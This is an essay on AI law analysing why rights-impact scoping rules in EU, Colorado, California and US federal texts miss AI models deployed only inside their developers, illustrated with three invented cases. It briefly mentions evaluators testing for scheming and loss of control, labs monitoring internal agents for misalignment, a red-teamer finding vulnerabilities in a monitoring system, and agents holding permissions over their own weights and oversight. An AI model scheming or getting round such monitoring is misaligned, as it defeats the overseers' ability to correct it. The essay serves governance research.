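# Why rules based on effects on individuals miss AI systems that never face the public

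## What a scoping rule does, and three systems to test it on

Each law on artificial intelligence (AI) contains a scoping criterion, a condition that determines which systems, uses or companies the law covers. The law's duties, such as testing, documentation or accident reports, apply only to those that meet this condition. Many laws use a rights-impact test, which covers a system if it affects an individual's rights or access to things such as work, credit, housing or care. Others cover a system once its developer offers it to customers or the public.

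Both conditions suit software that ranks job applicants, or a chatbot. They apply less clearly to a model that a company trains and keeps for its own staff, to software that runs a power grid, or to AI agents that carry out AI research. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Whether existing law already covers those uses is disputed. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European Union's AI Act may cover models they never release. Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary.

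So the claim that rights-impact tests miss these systems needs checking for each law and each system, because it may hold for only some of them. A system outside an AI law may still be covered by an older one, such as a grid-safety rule. AI laws mostly exempt military and intelligence systems expressly, so those are a separate subject.

### The parts of a scoping rule

A scoping rule has four parts: the thing it regulates, the event that triggers the duties, a threshold, and the exemptions.

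A scoping rule can apply to a model, a system, a use or a company. A model is the trained network, meaning its architecture and weights. A system is the model plus what surrounds it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on the in-house use of AI, includes prompts and retrieval databases in the system because they strongly influence what it can do. A law on uses might cover a program when an employer screens applicants with it, but not when the same employer plans deliveries with it. A law on companies starts from the developer and then covers some or all of what that developer runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also started from the developer in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a voluntary exercise. It assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI company by company, and planned to repeat the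 exercise periodically whether or not anyone had released a model.

EU law uses two events to decide what is in scope, placing on the market and putting into service. Placing on the market means first making a system or model available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the Union, either to an outside user or for the provider's own use. The AI Act's clause on scope applies both events to AI systems, but only placing on the market to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. A developer that keeps its technology in-house therefore faces a different legal question depending on whether the regulator treats that technology as a model or a system.

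Thresholds exclude small firms and minor systems. They are usually numerical, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the developer's revenue, but some are qualitative. One duty in California's 2025 frontier AI law depends on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, a term the statute does not define. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list this among several gaps in US and EU rules.

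Exemptions can undo the other three parts. The AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It separately exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. How long this second exemption lasts depends on whether in-house use counts as putting into service. If it does, the exemption ends when staff begin to use the system for its intended purpose. If it does not, a model that its developer never sells could stay exempt indefinitely. Legislators still have reasons to be generous, because, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge, a badly drawn line can put compliance costs on legitimate research.

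In the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of September 2025, the sanction does not match the risks that evaluators are told to look for. The bill directs them to look for "loss-of-control scenarios" and for "scheming behavior", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that can edit its developer's code and start training runs is an obvious place to look for either. But the bill's sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying, and it defines "deploy" as releasing the system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that keeps the model in its own custody cannot break the ban.

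The bill may still reach such a company. It requires every developer of advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and Kwon and Casper think that in-house research could arguably count as such use. But officials can only request material from developers they know about, and they have little reason to ask about a model that stays inside the company. The bill includes the right risk in its list of things to test for, but its ban depends on an event that may never happen.

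### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and most later writers follow them. Kwon and Casper add that the system must be operational and doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development, when engineers are still building it.

Testers run the model too, so a scoping rule needs to distinguish running it to learn about it from running it to get something done. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a usable version of this distinction. The developer would file a fingerprint of a model version's weights with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days afterwards (ten at first, possibly rising to 90) staff could use that version only for safety testing. Continuing to train the version's own weights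 would not count as using it.

In practice, a model can pass from experiment to something the company relies on without any single moment of deployment, which is awkward for any law whose duties begin with an event. Pistillo notes from Anthropic's documentation that the company gave its staff successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while late-stage training was still going on. Its staff also used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of that model's development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before that wide use began, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

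Limited release to selected customers is external deployment. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, on which Stix and colleagues drew for their definition, counts release to private customers as external, just like release to the general public. Outsiders who are not customers are harder to classify. Pistillo collects several definitions of internal deployment. Meta's includes only use by Meta personnel, while one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also allows use by a few outside experts. Stix and colleagues are not quite consistent, since they define internal deployment by exclusivity but list government partners, outside evaluators and artists in early-access programmes among the possible users of an internal system. A sensible reading is that a model counts as released if outsiders use it for their own work, but not if they only evaluate it. Giving artists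 early access would then be limited release.

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the same model is also on sale. They reserve the term "unreleased" for models that only the developer can use. Their approach is persuasive on risk, because a model that can alter the training pipeline is no safer there if customers can also rent it. For legal scope, though, whether only the developer can use the model is the more useful test. A sale or release triggers many of these laws, so the doubtful cases are models that have been neither sold nor released.

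Internal deployment can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate over whether Anthropic and OpenAI should reserve future frontier models for internal use. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased model was behind the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

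### How internal systems differ from released ones

Developers train released models to refuse harmful requests and add content filters and usage limits. Inside the company, staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use such versions for research, accepting the extra risk because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. Stix and colleagues argue that safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and that a company has less reason to accept this when no customer sees the result. They concede that much of this was speculative in 2025 because public evidence was lacking.

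Some evidence published since then points more to different safeguards than to missing ones. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also monitors its own agents, and it let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking part of its monitoring and security system. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. A law that required only refusal training and content filters would do little to show whether these controls work.

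Systems also differ in their permissions, meaning what they are technically able and allowed to do. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers. An internal research system may be able to read the company's proprietary code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues sort such permissions into access (to computing power or confidential research, say), writing (producing new code) and execution (committing that code to the company's repository, or acting through other software). They conjecture that, without deliberate limits, companies might let a system hold all of these permissions over its own weights and oversight mechanisms, or over those of its successor.

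The staff also have wider powers, and some can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Kwon and Casper point out that such an employee could redirect the system towards harmful goals, on purpose or through a badly written prompt.

Visibility may matter most to a regulator. Once a model is on sale, users report faults, researchers and competitors examine it, and journalists write about it, whatever its developer discloses. A model used only internally gets almost none of this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where the regulator receives trial protocols before testing starts.

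Companies sometimes give outside evaluators access, but on their own terms. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, all four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Each could redact its own non-public information and, until it had approved such information for the report, could withdraw without any public notice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits more clearly. The evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. If evaluators with that much access can publish so little of their evidence, a regulator who depends on press reports and public summaries will see even less.

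### Three invented cases

The three cases below are invented. Each is simpler than anything a real company would run, so that it is easy to see why a law covers or misses it.

Case A is a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations by a firm with $2 billion in annual revenue. About 3,000 staff use it, with write access to the company's code, and the firm never sells it or offers it to outsiders. These figures put Case A above the main numerical thresholds in US state frontier laws and the EU's AI Act, so if one of those laws misses it, the reason must be what the law regulates, the event that triggers it, or an exemption. Nobody applies to this model for a job or a loan, so there is little for a rights-impact test to assess.

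Case B is an AI system that an electricity utility builds in-house on a small model to schedule generation and switch lines for 4 million customers. This is also internal deployment, since the utility is both the developer and the only user, but most of the literature has a different kind in mind. Stix and colleagues leave small, specialised systems out of their analysis because, with a few exceptions, they think such systems are less likely to pose severe risks. That limit is reasonable for a paper but would be a poor one for a law on power grids, because the damage from a switching error depends on what the system controls and very little on how much computing went into training it. Case B is also the hardest of the three for a rights-impact test, because a blackout cuts people off from a service they depend on, yet the system never makes a decision about any one of them.

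In Case C, the firm from Case A gives 40% of its research computing to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents design and run training experiments, and humans approve only the budget. This is AI-run research, meaning AI research and development in which AI systems choose, run or interpret a substantial share of the work. One of the disclosures Charnock and colleagues would prioritize is the proportion of changes to a frontier model's training pipeline that a human expert reviews. For the experiments in Case C, that proportion is zero. Yet the firm has released nothing and decided nothing about any individual, and it can truthfully describe the whole activity as research, a word that appears in the exemptions.

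## Rules that ask whether a person's rights or access to services are affected

The rights-impact test long predates today's AI. A French data protection law of 1978 barred officials and companies from judging a person's conduct solely from an automated profile. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread a similar rule across Europe, and its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has "legal effects" on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions the article covers, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment with no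 human involved.

The areas of life that AI laws name come largely from anti-discrimination law. The US Congress prohibited discrimination in employment in 1964, in housing in 1968 and in credit in 1974. The courts added a focus on outcomes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer's aptitude tests could be unlawful because of whom they excluded, even if the employer had not intended to discriminate.

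Current state laws draw on both European data protection law and US credit law. California's definition of profiling lists "performance at work, economic situation, health" and other attributes in almost the same words as the GDPR. Colorado's new statute accepts, in place of its own notices, those that lenders already send under two federal credit laws of the 1970s.

### The definitions and their status in December 2026

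Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, put duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems. According to the summary of a later bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning artificial intelligence systems*, the definition of "consequential decision" determined which systems were high-risk. The definition, which clearly echoes Article 22, covered decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, a consumer received one of eight things, including schooling, work, credit, housing and healthcare.

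That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the state's governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as a framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado relies on its existing anti-discrimination laws instead.

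The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and generates output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The law covers such technology only if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A consequential decision must concern a consumer's access, eligibility, selection or compensation in one of seven domains: education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. Decisions about pricing and other terms also count if they are likely to materially limit the person's access.

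SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. The attorney general must adopt implementing rules by the same date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the interim draft of 6 October 2026 go beyond the statute. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations jointly asked for stronger rules than those in the draft.

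California's test covers fewer systems. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. The decision must also be "significant", meaning that it gives or denies someone financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare.

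California gave these regulations final approval in September 2025, and the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. California exempts businesses below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado has no exemption for small organisations and includes nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

At the federal level, the relevant texts are two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. They bind only those agencies. The earlier memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), treats rights and safety separately. It defines "rights-impacting AI" as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision "concerning a specific individual or entity", with a "legal, material,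 binding, or similarly significant effect" on that party's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. "Safety-impacting AI" is AI that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, and its definition does not require a specific individual to be involved.

In April 2025, M-25-21 replaced that memo and merged the categories. OMB now defines "high-impact AI" as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on any of six interests. Only three of these concern rights and access. The others are human health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, and strategic assets. The memo was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the government's personnel office issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026),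 which gives guidance on applying the memo to recruitment.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers infrastructure, biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Apart from those on infrastructure, most entries involve a judgement about a person, such as whether to admit a student, shortlist an applicant, lend money or grant asylum. Influencing an election is a rare exception because the harm is collective.

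Article 6(3) then exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a provider must show that its system meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, or does preparatory work. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines treat these conditions as exhaustive and read them narrowly, so a provider cannot simply argue that its hiring tool is harmless. A listed system that profiles people always stays high-risk.

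The filter also cannot add an unlisted system to the category, however dangerous that system is; it can only remove listed ones. Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed there, and AI research is not one of them.

The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The European Commission (2026) states that the guidelines will not be binding even once adopted, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Companies have time to prepare, because the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

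### Four premises

The wording varies, but every rights-impact test in these texts covers a system only if four conditions hold: there is an identifiable person, the system produces a decision or other output about that person, the output helps cause what happens to them, and what happens is significant.

The laws differ most on how much the AI system must contribute to the decision. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court of Justice relaxed this in December 2023. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. California also covers only decisions made without real human involvement. OMB's test is whether the output is a "principal basis" for the decision, which Kupor interprets according to what happens in practice. An AI summary is generally not a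 principal basis if an official independently reviews the applicant's file and justifies the decision from it, but it is if officials merely approve what the system recommends. Colorado sets the lowest threshold, requiring only a factor that is more than trivial and affects the outcome.

Much of the argument over these laws in 2026 was about this link. Crenshaw, for example, wanted Colorado to narrow a presumption in the draft rules about when a tool materially influences a decision. What counts as material influence may determine whether the law applies to an employer with a screening tool. It makes no difference to the three invented cases, because each fails on another premise.

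| Premise | Case A: unreleased model | Case B: grid control | Case C: AI-run research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable person | Yes, the firm's staff | Yes, the utility's customers | No |
| Decision about that person | No | No | No |
| Causal link | Possible, through code that others later run | Yes, and almost immediate | Remote, through a later model |
| Significant effect | Possible, but on people nobody can name in advance | Yes, in a long blackout | Unknown at the time of the research |

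In Case A, the model that 3,000 staff use to write code, the employees are identifiable and the model processes personal data about them, if only because their names appear in the code repository. But its output is code, which is not a decision about anyone. If the model introduces a flaw that later lets intruders into a hospital's computers, it could help cause severe harm to patients without ever producing a score, ranking or recommendation about any of them.

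A firm like the one in Case A could still fall under Annex III unintentionally. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the regulator works out partly from the provider's documentation. Hogan Lovells warns that, under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose tool may count as high-risk if its documents do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the firm's internal manual leaves managers free to assess their teams with the model, the firm may have put a high-risk system into service. It would then have to meet requirements on risk management, logging and cybersecurity, which would be valuable for a model that can edit the company's code. The firm could avoid these requirements by banning personnel uses in the manual and enforcing the ban. Colorado's statute similarly excludes chatbots if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy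 forbids that use.

Case B, the utility's grid-control software, comes closest to meeting the test. The utility knows its 4 million customers by name and address, a wrong switching command can cut off a district within moments, and a long outage is plainly significant for someone on a home ventilator. The case fails only on the decision premise, because the software's output is about a power line and would be the same whoever the line served.

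If the software instead used payment records to choose which households to disconnect, each disconnection would be a decision about a customer, and Article 22 would probably apply. A test based on individual decisions can therefore cover one household's disconnection but miss a citywide blackout.

The AI Act's drafters seem to have seen this difficulty. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most Annex III systems, and Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but both articles leave out the infrastructure systems in Annex III. Colorado's law does not include electricity among its seven domains, and its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to technologies used for "system reliability". Legislators probably had computer systems in mind, since the phrase appears beside cybersecurity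 and spam filtering, but a utility's lawyers would cite it to claim an exemption.

M-24-10 would have covered Case B if a federal agency had run the system, because its list of uses presumed to be safety-impacting includes controlling the safety-critical functions of electrical grids. M-25-21 keeps a similar presumption for critical infrastructure. In both memos, the rights language alone would not cover the system, and the coverage comes from the safety language.

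Case C meets none of the four premises. The agents' output concerns datasets, training settings and model designs. Their experiments may eventually affect people, but only if the results shape a later model that the firm then releases or uses. By then, several other decisions separate the experiment from anyone harmed, and it is too late to supervise the experiment.

California's regulations could apply even to Case C, though for a reason unrelated to the research. Their list of significant decisions includes the "allocation or assignment of work for employees", which could cover the agents if they began assigning tasks to the firm's human researchers based on past performance, with no manager reviewing the assignments. The firm would then have to tell those researchers about the system and explain, on request, how it had reached its output about them, but it would not have to tell anyone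 what the agents were training.

### Internal systems that these tests do cover

Rights-impact tests apply whether or not a system has been sold. They cover a tool that a company builds and uses only on its own applicants and staff, even though this is fully internal deployment. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had spent several years developing a recruitment tool of this kind, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it and never offered it to anyone else. A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it, but a rights-impact test would cover a tool like it as soon as recruiters let it influence their choices.

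California's regulations are the most explicit. They list hiring, the assignment of work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. In Colorado, "consumer" includes employees as well as job applicants who live in the state. The statute's definition of "developer" excludes anyone who builds and uses a system internally without making it available to others for consequential decisions. This exclusion makes little difference, because a developer's main duties are to give documentation and updates to the organisations that use its system, and no other organisation uses an internal one. A company that uses its own tool to choose among applicants is still a "deployer", so it must tell people about the tool beforehand, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer human review as far as is commercially reasonable. The Colorado text is clearer about hiring and pay than about dismissal,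 because it defines the employment domain by opportunities that create an employment relationship, but its definition of an adverse outcome includes decisions that terminate someone's access to an opportunity.

Annex III also covers AI used in recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring, and the allocation of tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, reports that the Commission interprets the employment entry broadly and the infrastructure entry narrowly in its draft.

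Courts have applied Article 22 to such systems as well. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made automated decisions when its fraud-detection software led to drivers losing their accounts. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that the review was meaningful.

Under Kupor's guidance to federal agencies, using AI to recommend which applicants fail to meet the minimum qualifications is presumed to be high-impact. Using it to analyse how long completed recruitments took, or how well an assessment performed across all applicants, is generally not, because "no individual employment decision turns on the AI output." The agency, data and software could be identical in both cases.

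Rights-impact tests therefore miss only some of the AI that stays inside a company. They cover internal systems that judge people but not those whose output is about something else, such as code, power lines or experiments.

### The case for keeping the test narrow

The best argument for these laws is that the harms they address have already happened, often to people with little means of defending themselves. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS decide fraud cases, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that treated non-Dutch nationality as a warning sign when selecting childcare-benefit claims for checks. Officials pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters without good grounds, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Internal frontier models have a much shorter record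 of harm, even counting the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

Neither of those government systems needed anything like a frontier model, and a rights-impact test covers such systems better than the thresholds in newer AI laws. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations misses the simple scoring formulas used to refuse loans or stop benefits. The OMB memos state that no system is too simple to count as AI. California went further and left AI out of its definition. When a member of the public worried that companies would escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the duties apply to any technology that makes a significant decision, including technology that uses AI. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a similar shift in Colorado's new law, from regulating the technology to regulating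 its outcomes. A law written this way should also stay relevant longer than one tied to a particular kind of model.

A test that requires an affected individual also ensures that there is someone who can complain. A rejected applicant knows that something has happened, has a reason to challenge it, and can give a court specific facts. This matters especially in US federal courts, which hear a case only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury of their own. In Case C, neither the engineers nor anyone else has suffered such an injury so far.

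The advantage is smaller in Colorado than it sounds, because SB 26-189 gives individuals no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The notices it requires may still help someone bring a claim under ordinary anti-discrimination law, which would be hard to do if they never learned that software had ranked them.

Narrow tests also exclude most harmless software. Both states list calculators, spell-checkers, firewalls and spam filters among the technologies they exclude, though California attaches conditions. Colorado also exempts routine scheduling and customer service triage that do not materially influence anyone's access to a covered domain. Businesses still object to the costs. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of what compliance will cost, and that final rules will arrive only shortly before the law takes effect. Companies that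 struggle to prepare for a law about hiring and lending would find it harder to prepare for a much broader one.

These are good reasons to keep rights-impact tests focused, and they are compatible with a second test for systems that are dangerous for other reasons. M-24-10 contained both tests, and an agency's system could fall under either without anyone stretching the meaning of "rights".

### Reading the rights to life and security broadly

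Some lawyers might reply that no second test is necessary, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects life (Article 2) and liberty and security (Article 6). By this argument, an internal model or an automated research programme affects the most basic right if it could contribute to deaths on a large scale, for example through a blackout.

Human rights law gives this some support. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that had killed 39 people living nearby. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, although no official had made a decision about any individual victim. On that approach, Case B would not need the decision premise on which it fails.

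The right to security helps much less. In European human rights law, it mainly protects people from arbitrary detention and has little to do with unsafe machinery.

*Öneryıldız* also concerned what a state owes its residents. It may well support an argument that governments must regulate dangerous AI, but it does not widen the scope of existing statutes, and most of the statutes here have closed lists. A Colorado judge who thought a grid failure threatened the right to life would still have to find a consequential decision in one of seven domains. An EU judge would still have to find the system's purpose in Annex III or its role in a regulated product, because the reference to fundamental rights in Article 6(3) only removes systems from the high-risk category. The broad reading therefore requires new legislation, perhaps a clause covering any AI system that may affect the right to life.

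Such a clause would easily cover Case B. It would also cover software that plans delivery routes, since vans can kill pedestrians, and software that controls a bakery's ovens. Legislators could exclude trivial risks, but then whether it covered Cases A and C would depend on how likely an internal model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that. The firm would have to guess, before it started work, which experts a court would later believe.

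This is a serious problem for legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law requires of them. It is most serious where penalties are heavy, and companies that breach the AI Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission seems to see the danger, since in its draft guidelines on Article 6(3) it does not accept a general claim that a system is low-risk, and one that it is high-risk would be no easier to apply.

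The broad reading would also lose one of the main strengths of the narrow test, which is that it identifies someone who can bring a claim. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland over its climate policy on a complaint that an association brought on behalf of its members. The court rejected the complaints of four individual women because the policy had not affected them personally to a sufficient degree. Someone worried about Case A or Case C would be in a weaker position than those women, since they could not point to any effect and would probably not know that the system existed.

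Finally, the remedies would not fit Case B or Case C. Rights-impact laws mostly require companies to notify people, explain decisions, correct data and offer human review. In Case B, the utility could tell 4 million customers that software operates the switches and offer to correct their personal data, which the software does not use. In Case C, the AI firm would have nobody to notify. The laws would still not require the utility to test its software for switching errors or the AI firm to restrict what its agents can do.

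## Whether the EU AI Act covers a model used only inside its developer

Besides its rules on high-risk systems, the AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which has applied since August 2025 and does not depend on decisions about individuals. Its strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most capable models. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Case A, the unreleased model that 3,000 staff use, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, thirty times the threshold.

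Those duties would suit Case A much better than notices and explanations do. The firm owes them only if a company can place a model on the market without offering it to anyone.

### Different triggers for systems and models

Article 2(1)(a) of the Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. A provider based anywhere comes into scope if it places a system on the Union market or puts one into service there, but a provider of a general-purpose model does so only if it places the model on the Union market. Points (b) and (c) mention only systems. Point (b) covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, if they are established or located in the Union. Point (c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the Union.

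Under Article 3, "making available on the market" means supplying a system or model, free or for payment, for distribution or use on the Union market as part of a commercial activity. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. Only the definition of "putting into service" mentions the provider's "own use in the Union", and it covers systems but not models.

This distinction looks deliberate, because Article 1(2) repeats it. That article describes the Act as regulating the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems, but only the marketing of general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but not these provisions.

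The firm in Case A has connected its model to a coding tool and to its code repositories, so it runs an AI system. If staff in the Union use that system, the firm has put it into service. Helping programmers is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the firm has few duties for the system, mainly general ones such as taking measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI. The duties to look for dangerous capabilities and to secure the model apply to the model itself, and only if the firm has placed it on the market.

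The firm might also argue that its model is not a general-purpose model. The definition in Article 3(63) requires "significant generality". As a rough guide, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training the model in Case A took 3,000 times that many operations. But the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and the firm could argue that this exception applies because its 3,000 programmers do development work.

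That argument is weak if the exception covers only work on the model itself, which seems the natural reading. It is stronger for a model that only researchers use. Such a model could stay outside the definition permanently if in-house use never counts as placing it on the market.

### Recital 97

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the numbered notes that precede and explain the Act's articles, covers a company's use of its own general-purpose model. According to the recital, a provider's duties apply once the model is placed on the market, which includes building it into the provider's own AI system and making that system available or putting it into service. Putting a system into service includes own use, so a company can apparently place a model on the market by using it in its own AI system.

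Under the recital, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as that use does not affect the rights of natural persons.

A company is exempt from the duties only if the process it uses the model for is not essential to a product or service for third parties and does not affect anyone's rights. The duties therefore still apply if a company uses its model for a minor administrative task that affects people's rights, or for a process that affects nobody's rights but keeps its customers' service running.

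The Commission's guidelines list ways of placing a model on the market, such as offering it through a programming interface or uploading it for download. The last, less obvious way is using the model in an internal process, if that process is essential to supplying others with a product or service or if it affects people's rights in the Union. The recital excludes internal use only when neither condition holds, so the guidelines correctly change its "and" to "or". *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, by the law firm Freshfields, repeats the item on internal use without comment.

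The guidelines differ in some ways from the recital they restate. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market because it is part of a system in service, and the exemption then removes the duties. Under the guidelines, use that is essential or affects rights is itself an example of placing on the market, whether or not the company has built a system. The Commission also added the words "in the Union" to the condition about rights, for which the recital specifies no location.

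An effect on rights is one of two grounds on which the EU AI Act can cover an unreleased model, so the Act can cover a model that has no such effect. The Colorado and California laws, by contrast, cover a system only if it affects an individual.

The condition is also much vaguer than those state laws. It doesn't require a decision about anyone or a significant effect. Read literally, it covers nearly every internal model, because a company's code and documents contain its employees' names and data protection is a right. If judges borrowed the GDPR's standard of a legal or "similarly significant" effect, a coding model would rarely meet it. The guidelines leave both readings open.

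Either way, the condition can produce odd results. If a manager at the firm in Case A started using the model to rank her team, that would affect employees' rights, so the firm would have to assess the model for systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, which are unrelated to the ranking. The model's ability to rewrite the firm's code does bear on those risks, but it has no effect on whether the condition is met.

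For Case A the other condition matters more. In both the recital and the guidelines, the word "essential" describes the process in which the company uses the model. Writing and maintaining the code behind a software company's products is essential to providing them, whoever or whatever does it. On that reading, Case A meets the condition even if the firm argues that the model is not essential because its engineers could write the same software by hand, as they did a few years ago. A model that only summarised internal meetings would not meet it.

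This analysis may be unnecessary for the largest models. The next sentence of Recital 97 provides that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations because of their potential for harm. Since that sentence directly follows the exemption for internal use, "always" could well mean that the exemption does not apply to these models. The firm in Case A would then have to meet the obligations even if its staff used the model only for meeting notes.

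The adverb in the recital may instead refer to open-source models, whose providers get some exemptions under the Act but lose them when a model carries systemic risk. The Commission's example of internal use also doesn't distinguish between models with systemic risk and others. The stricter reading is plausible, but a regulator would take a risk by building a case on that one word.

### Pistillo's argument for coverage

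*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the research organisation Apollo Research, finds four ways Article 2(1) might cover internal use. The most direct is that the Article applies to putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for "own use". The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on who provides the inputs or reads the outputs, so making a system available to a company's own staff in the Union is a straightforward example of own use.

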